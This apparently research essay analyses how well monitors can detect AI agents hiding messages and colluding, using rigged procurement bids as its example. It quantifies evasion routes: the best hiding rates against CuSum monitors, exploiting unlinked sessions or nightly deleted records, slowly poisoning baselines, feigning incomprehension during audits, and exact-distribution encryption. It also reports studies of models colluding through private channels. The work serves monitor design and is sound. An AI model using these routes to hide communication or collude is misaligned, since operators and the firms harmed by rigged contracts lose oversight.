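Real messages arrive one at a time, so the running sum can jump past the threshold instead of just touching it, which makes the formulas approximate. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that the error disappears as the change shrinks, for both bell-curve and exponentially distributed scores. They also covered payloads that make bell-curve scores more spread out without raising their average.

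The delay as a fraction of G depends on the product G·D. If the product grows without limit, the delay is about ln(G·D)/D, a tiny fraction of G, and the test works. If it settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of G. If it shrinks to zero, the delay approaches G, so the alarm comes no sooner for a sender hiding information than for an honest one. Ramtin and colleagues call a sender covert if the delay grows in proportion to G, which requires D to be at most a constant divided by G.

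For bell-curve scores, a sender that keeps D at a given value hides √(2D)/s bits per message. With G = 1,000,000 and s = 0.5, the formulas give the following averages:

| D per message (nats) | Bits hidden per message | Messages before the alarm | Bits hidden before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 820 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.089 | 5,900 | 530 |
| 0.0001 | 0.028 | 36,700 | 1,040 |
| 0.0000054 | 0.0066 | 234,000 | 1,540 |
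| 0.000001 | 0.0028 | 464,000 | 1,310 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0009 | 757,000 | 680 |

Lorden's formula would give a delay of about 1,400 messages and a payload of 390 bits for the top row. It leaves out terms that become negligible only when G is enormous, and here they account for 40% of the result. The formula fails at D = 1/G, in the second row from the bottom, where it gives a delay of nearly 14 million messages even though an honest agent would set off the alarm after one million.

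A greedy sender is caught quickly, and an extremely timid one hides little even though it lasts almost as long as an honest agent. The largest payload lies in between, where D is about 5.4/G, and for any G it comes to about

0.77 · √G / s

This is the square-root law again, with G in place of *n*. Ramtin and colleagues reach the same result for what they call damage, the size of the change multiplied by the delay. Damage is greatest when D is of order 1/G, where it is of order √G. In the example, dividing the damage by *s* converts it to hidden bits. The square root appears because the monitor has to tolerate the chance variation in an honest record over about G messages, which moves the total score by about √G.

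At 10,000 messages a day, a sender using its best rate goes undetected for 23 days on average and leaks 1,540 bits, enough for the four bidding agents to fix 770 rounds. To halve the leak, the operator has to cut G to a quarter of its value, which raises false alarms from one every 100 days to one every 25 days.

These are averages, and an unlucky agent can do worse. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the probability that the sender finishes before any alarm. In their setup, the sender chooses both its power and how long it transmits, since a sender that stops early enough may never be noticed. An agent with only 200 bits to send can face much less risk than the table shows.

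An alarm also achieves little if the operator can't confirm it. Suppose staff investigate, find a set of well-formed bids, dismiss the alarm and restart the test. The agents can carry on at the same rate and leak about 24,000 bits in a year. But they will set off about 16 alarms in that time, compared with an average of between three and four for an honest fleet. An operator would notice the excess if it counted its dismissed alarms instead of treating each one separately.

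### A monitor tuned to the wrong rate

CuSum's likelihood ratio requires a value for P₁, so the monitor must assume a rate of hiding. The table is calculated for a monitor that always guesses this rate correctly. If the monitor guesses too high, it can miss a slow leak almost entirely, because the running sum climbs only when the actual shift in scores is more than half the assumed shift. Below that, the sum drifts down as it does for honest messages, but a little more slowly.

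If a monitor is tuned to the fast leak in the top row, 0.28 bits per message, and its threshold is set for G = 1,000,000, the sender can get the most information past it by leaking about 0.02 bits per message. The alarm then comes after 357,000 messages on average, by which time the agents have passed on about 7,400 bits, almost five times what they could get past a correctly tuned monitor.

The operator can reduce the loss by running several CuSum tests in parallel, each tuned to a different rate. With four tests, each needs a false-alarm interval of about 4G to keep the overall interval near G. Since the payload grows with the square root of the interval, this at most doubles the payload at any rate one of the tests is tuned to. In the example, that raises it to about 3,100 bits, still well below the 7,400 bits. Without evidence that a monitor covers slow rates, an estimate based on 0.77·√G/s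 will be too low.

### What memory is worth

A monitor can use a very sensitive test and still lose most of its power by starting afresh too often. Ker put the square-root law in terms of the space that a sender has to hide information in, and what counts as the space depends on how much of the record the monitor judges together. Suppose an operator divides *n* messages into *k* equal parts and judges each part separately. The safe payload in one part is z·√(n/k)/s, and there are *k* parts, so the total is

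k · z · √(n/k) / s = √k · z · √n / s

A monitor that judges the k parts separately therefore allows √k times the payload. For a million messages over a hundred days, with s = 0.5 and z = 3.09, a monitor that pools everything limits the agents to about 6,200 bits. If the operator deletes its records every night, the agents can hide about 620 bits a day, or 62,000 in total, which is ten times as much.

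Short memory also lets the payload grow faster. With nightly deletion, the payload can grow in proportion to the number of days, so the growth exponent γ is 1. An agent can then leak at a constant rate indefinitely, whereas under the square-root law the rate would have to fall over time.

The factor of √k assumes that the operator judges each day separately. An operator may instead remember its verdicts and treat a single positive day in a hundred as proof that the agent is hiding information. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole period at 0.001, it then has to lower each daily test's false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, but the agent has to pass all hundred tests. If the agent accepts a 50% chance of failing at least one, it can hide about 36,000 bits, roughly six times the pooled figure instead of ten. Keeping only the verdicts therefore recovers some, but not most, of what the operator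 lost by deleting the scores.

The parts can also be sessions or agents. If an operator scores each session of an agent without linking it to the others, an agent with 400 equal sessions can hide 20 times as much information as the pooled formula gives. To prevent this, the operator needs a way to recognise that the sessions belong together, which some proposals for monitoring agents try to provide.

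Pooling across agents can weaken the signal, however. If only *j* of *k* agents share the payload, a test of the whole fleet also includes the honest agents' noise. The fleet's pooled score then shifts by M·s/√n, where M is the payload in bits and *n* counts the messages of all *k* agents. Each guilty agent's own score shifts by √k/j times as much, so pooling the whole fleet gives a stronger signal only if *j* is greater than √k. With four colluding bidders among a hundred agents, each colluder's own score shifts 2.5 times as much as the fleet's, although testing a hundred agents separately requires a stricter threshold, which offsets part of this gain. Pooling the records of exactly those four would give the strongest signal, and an operator might try this with groups that have a motive to collude, such as the regular bidders for one type of contract.

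By the same arithmetic, if an agent hides information on only five days out of a hundred, judging each day separately works better than pooling all hundred. CuSum handles this case fairly well because it looks for the most suspicious recent stretch of messages, whatever its length.

### What pooling costs

Storage is the smallest problem. CuSum stores one number per agent for each rate it is tuned to, and the monitor can discard a message as soon as it has updated the sum. Even if the operator keeps every score, at four bytes each, a fleet that sends 10,000 messages a day produces about 15 megabytes of scores a year.

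But the operator still needs the messages as well as the scores. When an alarm goes off, someone has to read the bids to find out whether anything is wrong. And if a better detector becomes available, the operator can run it only on saved messages. Doubling *s* halves the leak under an endless test too, so being able to rescore a year of old messages is valuable.

Keeping the messages raises privacy concerns. Bids contain prices, customers' names and business plans, and on a shared platform they belong to firms that compete with one another. Even a running sum requires a lasting identity for each user, so an operator that promises not to link a user's sessions can't keep a sum across them. A reasonable compromise might be to keep scores for years and full messages for a month or two. In the example, the average delay is 23 days, so the relevant messages would usually still be available. If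 an agent leaked more slowly, the operator might delete the messages before detecting the leak.

A test on a full year's record is more sensitive than a monthly one, but its result comes only after the agents have rigged a year of contracts. CuSum raises an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence, although detecting a slow leak may still take weeks. An operator can run CuSum every day and a pooled test at the end of each quarter, as long as it divides its tolerance for false alarms between the two.

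The longer a monitor accumulates evidence, the smaller the harmless change that can set off a false alarm. At the sender's best rate in the example, the payload raises the average score by only 0.0033 standard deviations. If a new tender template or a software update raised honest scores by the same amount, the alarm would go off just as soon.

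## Checking what each side knows about honest output

A small change in honest scores can look like a leak, so an estimate of how much agents could hide depends on how well the monitor knows honest output. It also depends on how well the sender knows it. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) notes that researchers sometimes leave these assumptions unstated, even though the assumptions determine which law applies.

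| Knowledge of honest output | Growth of the safe payload at a fixed risk |
|---|---|
| The sender knows it exactly | In proportion to *n* |
| Only the monitor knows it exactly | √n |
| The monitor learns from examples, and their number keeps pace with *n* | √n, with a larger constant |
| The monitor learns from a fixed number of examples | In proportion to *n*, once *n* is much larger than that number |
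| The monitor's baseline is wrong by a fixed amount | In proportion to *n*, once *n* is large |

### A sender that can match honest output exactly

If a sender's output has exactly the same probabilities as honest output, the relative entropy between them is zero however long the record becomes, so pooling the record gives a monitor no evidence. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008), proved that such a sender can still hide a fixed number of bits per cover element, so the growth exponent γ is 1. Earlier methods that matched honest output exactly could hide only a shrinking share of the record as it grew. The proof assumes that the elements are independent and that the sender knows their probabilities exactly.

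The limit on the payload is then the entropy of honest output, which measures how unpredictable that output is. If honest agents open 28% of messages with "Hi" and 72% with "Hello", each greeting has an entropy of about 0.855 bits, so a million greetings could carry up to 855,000 bits. By comparison, the square-root law at D = 0.005 nats limited a million elements to about 1,470 bits.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, used a slightly weaker standard, asking whether any monitor with realistic computing power could tell the difference. They proved that secure hiding is possible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford let the monitor know the honest probabilities, the hiding method and everything the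 sender has sent so far. The monitor can also choose the message to hide, and lacks only the key. The sender doesn't need to know any probabilities if it can sample what an honest sender would write next. Ker noted that hiding by sampling alone takes a lot of work and allows only a very small payload.

To avoid detection, a sender's model of honest output has to match actual honest output extremely closely. Suppose the model is slightly off, so that each message contributes 0.00001 nats of evidence. After about 480,000 messages, the total is 4.8 nats, which under the bell-curve model separates the honest and guilty scores by 3.09 standard deviations. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would then catch half of such senders.

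For the same reason, Wang and Moulin object to one of Cachin's definitions, under which a method is perfectly secure if the relative entropy per element shrinks to zero, even if the total grows without limit. In the simplified model with I = 1, a sender that changes 31,600 elements in a million adds only 0.0005 nats per element, but the total is 500 nats, which any competent monitor would catch.

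### Why language models make this a practical concern

In 2009, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* described a perfectly secure method for complex covers, such as digital media, as unlikely ever to be built. According to Ker, the security researcher Rainer Böhme has argued that the true distribution of such covers is unknowable. A photograph, for example, records part of the world, and nobody has a complete model of the world.

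For text from a language model, by contrast, the honest distribution is available exactly for a given model and context. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software draws one of these tokens. Anyone who runs the model can read those probabilities.

The sender has to match what an honest agent would write in the same context. Hopper and colleagues build this into their definition of honest output, which gives the probability of the next message given all earlier ones. Their example is internet packets, which carry consecutive sequence numbers. A warden would become very suspicious if a sender's packets all had odd numbers, even if each looked normal by itself. For a bidding agent, the context includes its instructions, the tender, its earlier bids and the results of its tool calls. An agent instructed to collude has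 a different context from an honest one, so even its ordinary output may differ. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, found that knowing too little about past states can be catastrophic for the sender.

Also, the software around the model normally draws the agent's tokens, and the agent may have no way to see their probabilities. Exact matching therefore seems more plausible for a firm that has modified the software running its agent than for an agent acting alone.

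Agents of rival firms may also lack the shared key that a sender and receiver would normally use. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two parties can communicate covertly even if they have never met or exchanged a secret. The method works only against monitors with limited computing power, which includes all real ones, and both agents would have to follow the same protocol.

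Even perfect hiding conceals only the messages. If the bidders act on what they learn, the pattern of prices and winners will differ from honest competition, and an operator can test for that separately. The operator can also reduce the room for hiding by restricting the format of bids. A form with a few fixed fields allows much less choice than a two-page cover letter, and under exact matching the maximum payload falls in proportion to that choice. An estimate that allows for exact matching should count the free choices in the record, because a longer record of the same messages does not help the monitor.

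### When the monitor has to learn from examples

The square-root law holds if the monitor knows honest output exactly and the sender does not. Ker calls this assumption conservative for a sender, because it prevents the sender from underestimating the monitor. But it is optimistic for an operator who wants to know what its monitor could have missed.

Real monitors learn from examples. In Ker's model, the monitor has *m* messages that it knows to be honest and *n* messages to judge. Each message has one of two values, such as "Hi" or "Hello", and the monitor compares the share of "Hi"s in the two sets. Both shares contain random error, so the noise in the difference is proportional to

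√(1/m + 1/n)

The outcome depends on the ratio of *f*, the fraction of messages that the sender changes, to this quantity. If the ratio grows without limit, the monitor can eventually make both of its error rates arbitrarily small. If the ratio shrinks to zero, every unbiased test eventually performs little better than guessing. A test is unbiased if it is never more likely to accuse an honest sender than a guilty one. Ker needed this restriction to exclude lucky guesses, since a monitor that happened to assume the right share of "Hi"s would need no examples.

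The same reasoning extends the simple formula for agents. If the monitor estimates the average honest score from *m* messages, then

safe payload = (z · √n / s) · √(1 + n/m)

With z = 3.09 and s = 0.5, as before, this gives:

| Honest messages in the baseline | Safe payload in 100,000 messages | Safe payload in 1 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1,950 bits | 6,200 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2,050 bits | 8,700 bits |
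| 100,000 | 2,800 bits | 20,500 bits |
| 10,000 | 6,500 bits | 62,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 19,600 bits | 196,000 bits |

A baseline as large as the record raises the safe payload by only 41%, and adding more examples helps the monitor little. In the bottom row, ten times as many messages allow ten times the payload, so the square-root law no longer protects the operator. In one of the intermediate cases Ker covers, the number of examples grows with √n and the payload can grow almost as fast as n^0.75. If an operator collects honest messages only during a pilot project, its baseline will shrink relative to the record every month, and its monitor will become less effective.

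The examples also have to come from the same kind of source as the output being monitored. Ker imagines investigators who work out which model of camera a suspect used and buy one, or seize the suspect's own. For agents, the equivalent would be running the same model, with the same instructions and tools, on test tenders where it has nobody to signal to. A platform operator can't do this if it doesn't know which models its suppliers use. Ker warns that, over a long enough record, even the smallest mismatch between the examples and a sender's honest output will lead the monitor to accuse honest senders almost every time.

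### A sender that learns as well

Ker also briefly considers a sender that, like the monitor, can learn. It studies its own honest output and imitates it. Even if the monitor knows honest output exactly, this sender is safe in the long run as long as the fraction of output it replaces shrinks towards zero, however slowly, so its payload can grow almost in proportion to *n*.

Suppose a sender estimates the share of "Hi"s from *n* greetings. By a rough calculation, the error in its estimate would shift the total number of "Hi"s by about one standard deviation if it replaced every greeting, and by about a tenth of that if it replaced 10% of them. This holds whether the record has a thousand greetings or a billion.

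Ker left out the proof for lack of space, and the result applies only to independent elements with two possible values. Hiding programs of the time did not learn about their covers in this way. Language models are very good at imitating text, so agents might come closer to doing so, but their messages also contain far more patterns that they could get wrong.

### A baseline that is slightly wrong

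More examples reduce random error but don't help if they come from the wrong source. Ker had already run into this problem in the 2006 tests on photographs. On the main collection of 14,000 pictures, the detector's average score for clean pictures was 0.00018, close enough to zero. On other kinds of picture, such as colour images that had never been compressed, the average was often 0.005 or more, so these clean pictures looked at least 0.5% full of hidden data.

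An error of 0.005 hardly matters for a single picture, because it is about half the typical spread of the scores. But it is five times the average payload pooling reliably detected in 4,000 pictures. A pooled detector cannot distinguish such a bias from a sender who fills 0.5% of every picture, so on a large set it would flag nearly everyone.

Training the detector on the right kind of picture removed the bias, but the bias varied between sources. Ker suggested that the monitor either decide how much bias is possible and ignore any smaller shift, or use the likelihood-ratio test to estimate the bias from the suspect pictures. The second method still detects a cluster of full pictures, but it misses a payload spread evenly over all the pictures, because that looks exactly like a bias.

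### The floor under pooled detection

Suppose an operator knows only that the true average honest score is within *b* standard deviations of its baseline. To keep its false-alarm rate, it has to ignore a shift of *b* in the average score, in addition to the usual allowance of z/√n for chance. The average shift is M·s/n for a payload of M bits, so

safe payload = (z · √n + b · n) / s

The table compares an exact baseline with one that may be off by 0.01 standard deviations, again with z = 3.09 and s = 0.5.

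| Messages | Exact baseline | Baseline uncertain by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 620 bits | 820 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,950 bits | 3,950 bits |
| 1 million | 6,200 bits | 26,200 bits |
| 10 million | 19,500 bits | 219,500 bits |

The allowances for chance and for baseline error are equal when *n* is (z/b)², or about 95,000 messages. Pooling more messages than that gains little. With 95,000 messages, the agents can hide about 0.04 bits per message, and further pooling cannot bring the rate below b/s, or 0.02 bits. In a fleet that sends 10,000 messages a day, 0.02 bits per message is 200 bits a day, enough for the four bidding agents to fix a hundred rounds every day for as long as the platform runs. If the true honest average is at the bottom of the uncertain range, the agents could hide twice as much.

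Only a more accurate baseline or a more sensitive detector can lower this floor, not a different false-alarm rate or a longer monitoring period. CuSum has the same floor, because the operator must set the test so that an honest shift of 0.01 doesn't trigger it. The sender that earlier got the most information past a well-tuned CuSum test moved the average score by only 0.0033, so a monitor with this baseline would have almost no chance of telling it from an honest sender.

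An operator also needs about 95,000 honest messages to build a baseline that estimates the honest average to within 0.01, with the same allowance of 3.09 standard errors. The baseline is therefore accurate enough to check a record with roughly as many messages, in line with Ker's result.

Detection of hidden radio signals has a similar floor. If a listener knows the noise power in its own receiver only to within 1%, it can't detect a steady signal that adds less than 1%, however long it listens. Chance variation in the measured power falls to 1% after about 20,000 samples, and further listening achieves little. If the intended receiver has the same noise power, a signal at 1% of that power could carry up to about 7,200 bits in a million uses of the channel. If the listener knew its noise exactly, a limit of D = 0.005 would allow 102 bits. The 7,200-bit maximum also grows in proportion to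 *n*.

A radio listener that knows when the sender is silent can measure the noise then and keep improving its estimate. An operator needs an equivalent way to measure the agents' honest output, such as regular test runs in which the agents have no partner.

### Why baselines for agents drift

An agent's honest output can change much faster than a camera's noise. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that normal reasoning varies substantially between language models and training methods, so a baseline from one model may not fit another. Developers update their models, and a supplier may switch to a different one without telling the platform. A new tool changes what an agent looks up and how it reports the results.

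A change in the mix of tasks can shift the average honest score, even if the agent does each task exactly as before. Suppose long reports score 0.2 standard deviations higher than short replies on average, and their share of messages rises from 20% to 25%. The average honest score then rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which is the whole allowance in the example. An operator can avoid this error by keeping a separate baseline for each type of task. Comparing agents with their peers can cancel changes that affect all of them equally.

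How often a baseline needs renewing depends on how fast it drifts and how many honest messages the operator can get. Suppose honest scores drift steadily by 0.001 standard deviations a day and the operator produces 1,000 honest test messages a day. If it averages the last *T* days of tests, its baseline is on average T/2 days out of date, and the total allowance for error is

b = 0.001 · T/2 + 3.09 / √(1,000 · T)

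The best window is about 21 days, because a shorter one leaves too few examples and a longer one includes too many old ones. This gives a *b* of about 0.032, so the floor is 0.064 bits per message, or 640 bits a day for the whole fleet. Increasing the testing tenfold, to 10,000 messages a day, as many as the fleet itself sends, shortens the best window to about ten days but only roughly halves the floor, to about 300 bits a day.

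The drift rate in this example is assumed, and an operator would have to measure its own. But the calculation suggests that an operator with a fleet this size would have to renew its baseline continuously, using tests no more than a few weeks old.

Sudden changes are worse than steady drift because after a model update, the operator has to discard its old examples and start again. After one day it has only 1,000 test messages, so *b* is about 0.1 and the agents could hide nearly 2,000 bits a day. An operator that learns of an update in advance should run its tests before the new model goes live.

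Updating the baseline from the agents' ordinary output saves money, but if some agents are already hiding information, their payload becomes part of the baseline. An agent that increased its payload slowly enough could shift the baseline so that the monitor classified the larger payload as normal.

### Measuring whom a message helps

Anwar and colleagues argue that the usual approach is circular for language models' reasoning, because an auditor trying to find hidden information must already know which examples contain none in order to describe honest reasoning. They propose measuring what a message does for its receiver instead.

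The auditor needs a suspected receiver and a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the code. Anwar and colleagues call this trusted model the Sentinel. Both models attempt the same task with and without the message, and the "steganographic gap" is the receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's. Suppose the task is to predict which of four firms will win the next round. Both models are right 25% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is always right and the Sentinel stays at 25%, so the gap is 75 percentage points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap of 1, which means that only the receiver can use the information.

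Checking what each side knows could reveal a hidden message even if the message has exactly the same distribution as honest output, because the auditor doesn't test whether the message looks unusual. It is the only approach here that could detect hiding this perfect, provided the receiver uses what it learns.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to use codes or simulated the codes, because the models available to them were only weakly able to hide information. In one experiment, models kept track of a series of coin flips, and some learned to write code words in place of "heads" and "tails". The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver used four code words and the Sentinel knew none. It fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel knew two of the four, and it was about zero when the receiver and the Sentinel were the same model.

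The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In another test, the experimenters scrambled the words in a piece of reasoning but left the numbers intact. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer to a mathematics problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to notice remarks about being evaluated. Similarly, an auditor that asked about prices might find nothing if the bidding agents were exchanging winners' names.

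The measure also misses codes that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative or positive tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The original model, without this training, could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. If two bidding agents colluded through an equally obvious code, the operator would have to notice it by other means.

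Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The auditor must be able to intercept a message and show it to both models, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect within the test. The operator of a procurement platform usually can't meet the first condition, because it can't run its suppliers' agents. A developer or a company that hosts the agents might be able to run them, but an agent that recognised the test could pretend not to understand the message.

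Baseline error also arises here if the Sentinel's ability doesn't match the receiver's. A weaker Sentinel sometimes gained more from ordinary reasoning than the receiver did, which made the gap negative. If only one message in fifty contains a hidden bit, the receiver's average improvement is small, and even a slight mismatch in ability could hide it. The gap is measured in task performance, such as percentage points of accuracy, so it does not directly measure how many bits the agents exchanged.

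### Complexity and perplexity

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, looks for a trace that hidden information must always leave. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Shportko argues that if a sender rewrites a cover to include a payload without changing its meaning, then

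K(rewritten text) ≥ K(cover) + K(payload) − O(log n)

where *n* is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a comparatively small correction. Any substantial payload would therefore make the text more complex.

The proof has a serious flaw in its definition of "the same meaning". Two texts qualify if some description exists from which a short, fixed program can reconstruct either one. Any two texts meet this condition, because the description can contain both. The proof then assumes that the description can be recovered from the rewritten text, which the definition doesn't guarantee. If we require the description to be recoverable from each text, a short program can reconstruct either text from the other. Their complexities are then almost equal, which leaves no room for a substantial payload.

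The inequality also would not make hidden information detectable in general. A monitor normally sees only the rewritten text and has to compare it with honest texts. If a sender matches the honest distribution exactly, its texts are on average just as complex as honest ones.

The experiment is more useful than the theorem. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Shportko used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The experiment used the Binoculars score, which other researchers had designed to recognise machine-written text and which is a ratio based on the perplexities of two related models. A language model hid three bits in each sentence of 300 short texts, and another model then paraphrased the texts to disrupt the hidden bits. The average score was 1.65 before paraphrasing and 1.34 afterwards. A paired test gave t = 5.11, which means that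 chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million trials.

However, Shportko compared the texts with their paraphrases, not with the honest originals. Paraphrasing by a language model might lower the score of any text, with or without a payload. The paraphrases also still carried hidden information, since a decoder could read 55% of the sentences correctly, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing changes the score, but it does not isolate the effect of the payload.

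The score would be a weak detector for single messages, because it fell after paraphrasing in only 63% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Texts with roughly ten hidden bits scored about 0.43 standard deviations higher than their paraphrases. If the payload caused the whole difference, the shift per bit, *s*, is about 0.04, less than a tenth of the 0.5 in the earlier examples. A monitor that pooled 100,000 such scores at z = 3.09 could then miss about 24,000 bits. It might miss even more, because one text scored 14.6, more than ten standard deviations above the average, and such heavy tails make averaging less reliable.

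An operator could improve the test by paraphrasing messages it knows to be honest and measuring how far their scores fall. It would then compare each new message with a paraphrase of that message, which should cancel some of the differences between topics and tasks. But the operator would still need honest messages and would have to repeat the measurement whenever the agents or the paraphrasing model changed.

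## Judging detectors built for groups of AI agents

Most of the methods so far come from work on photographs and radio signals. Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether language-model agents can collude secretly and whether a monitor can catch them. These studies report how often a detector catches collusion, but not *s*, the amount each hidden bit shifts the detector's score. They do show which kinds of evidence a monitor can rely on.

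### What agents can do, and what they do unprompted

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that language models had only a limited ability to hide messages, but that this ability was rising faster than the ability of equally capable models to catch them. GPT-4, now long out of date, did much better than its predecessors. They also explained how secret collusion could arise without anyone intending it. If training rewards an agent for winning contracts and penalises it when a monitor catches it colluding, secret collusion can score higher than either honesty or open collusion. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues later showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that this kind of pressure can indirectly produce hidden collusion.

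In the usual test of whether models can communicate secretly, one model hides a message, another tries to read it, and the experimenters count how many messages arrive intact. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) describes a weakness in this test, which is that a failure doesn't show whether the hiding or the reading went wrong. If only the reading did, the text still contains the message, and a better reader could extract it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a pair of agents can't communicate.

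Agents' ability to collude also differs from their inclination to do so. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models by giving two members of a cooperative team a private channel without otherwise changing their instructions. With 11 of the models, the pair did better relative to their teammates than they had without the channel. A language model that read the messages raised its rating for collusion by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for only two models. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15.

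Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get the chance. The positive results from 11 of the 19 models are weak support for this, because if the channel had no effect and each model's result were a coin flip, 11 or more would still come out positive about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more would be about 1%. A private channel also lets two agents talk more, which could help them even if they don't intend to hurt anyone, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from collusion. Agents clearly favour each other when told to, but it is much less certain how many do so by default.

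### Detectors that see only messages and tool calls

The operator of a shared platform usually has only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing to work with. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) describes a detector for this situation, which runs several text-based tests on repeated runs of the same group of agents and combines them into one verdict. Ghanem notes that the detector adapts only to variations within one family of hiding methods and that its test environments have no tools, so how well it would work on a platform like the procurement example is unknown.

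One test in such detectors estimates mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the opening word of a bid always told the partners which of four firms would win next, it would carry two bits about the winner, while in honest bidding it would carry none. But chance makes the estimate positive even for honest agents. With four possible openings, four possible winners and 100 rounds, the estimate for honest agents averages about 0.065 bits per round, and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 requires a threshold of about 0.2 bits. A code that carried the full two bits would be far above that threshold and easy to detect.

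The threshold is inversely proportional to the length of the record. If the agents never change their code and share no key, they can pass only about 14 bits about the winners before the monitor has an even chance of catching them, whether the record has a hundred rounds or a million. This limit is far tighter than the square-root law, but it holds only if the monitor has picked the right feature. It also disappears if the agents share a key and encrypt the payload, because an outsider then can't learn anything about the winner from the opening word.

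In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested other text monitors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted on two options. In 1,000 runs, some members had a private instruction to push the worse option without anyone noticing. In another 1,900, nobody colluded, although some members had other kinds of private instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, two trained text classifiers and two language models caught between 10% and 25% of the attempts before the vote.

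The discussions contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also built a classifier that knew every member's public position in every round, and it detected only 5%. Their ordinary text monitors detected up to five times as many, so the classifier's result can't be, as they treat it, an upper limit for monitors that read the conversation. Tone and wording evidently revealed some colluders who hid their opinions.

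Such results depend heavily on when the detector is applied. After the vote, the same two language models scored very well because their input showed who had voted for the worse option. A rule that flagged any run with such a vote performed almost perfectly without using the discussion at all. An operator that wants to stop bid rigging before the contract is signed needs results from before the outcome was known.

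### Detectors that look at outcomes

*Colosseum* also describes a way to look for collusion in agents' actions. It measures regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. If an agent earned six points and could have earned ten, its regret is four. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it.

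This detects collusion that leaves no trace in the conversation. It also detects what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", where agents plan to cheat but mostly don't. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the hospital as a whole performed as well as it did with honest agents. An operator who watched only the hospital's overall performance would have missed the collusion.

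To use the method in *Colosseum*, an auditor must already know which agents form the coalition, and must know each agent's rewards well enough to work out the best alternative. A procurement platform usually lacks this information. Its operator doesn't know the suppliers' costs, so it can't calculate what an honest bid would have been. *Colosseum* mainly reports average changes for each model rather than judging single runs, so its main results come with no false-alarm rate. To use the measure as an alarm, an operator would have to run many honest teams and see how often a large advantage arises by chance.

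### Detectors that read a model's internals

A company that runs all the agents itself can examine their activations, the large sets of numbers a language model calculates as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in these numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell colluding agents from honest ones, used it to score every agent in a group, and combined the scores into one verdict. Their benchmark, NARCBench, begins with 50 committee scenarios in which two of four members collude.

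They report most results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the original committees, the probes reached 1.00 for all four models tested. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to games of blackjack in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another, using a newly invented code each time. The best way of combining scores reached at least 0.99 for every model. A commercial language model that had seen examples and read the conversations caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

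Collusion was harder to detect in new kinds of task. On six of these, including sabotage of code reviews and slanted news coverage, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs, and one false alarm among 36 is 2.8%. The blackjack test had 20 honest runs, so a detector that wrongly flagged 14% of honest games would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

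Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several interactions. On the bell-curve model, catching 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1% means the honest and guilty curves are about two standard deviations apart. Four independent runs with the same agents would double that distance and raise detection to about 96%. But this works only if the errors are independent. If a probe gives an honest agent a high score because of something in the agent's instructions, the score will be high in every run, and pooling will make the false accusation look more certain.

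Mohsin and Rahman found that instructions do have this effect. Their committees included agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused to collude. A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46), and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 6% of attempts before the vote. The earlier tests couldn't have revealed this because the agents given the instruction were exactly the ones that colluded.

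Training on refusers as examples of honest agents raised detection to 86%, but the new probe still relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders had the instruction but never acted on it. They trained a different probe on agents that all had the same instructions and made their own choice. This probe came closer to detecting the decision itself, and it caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

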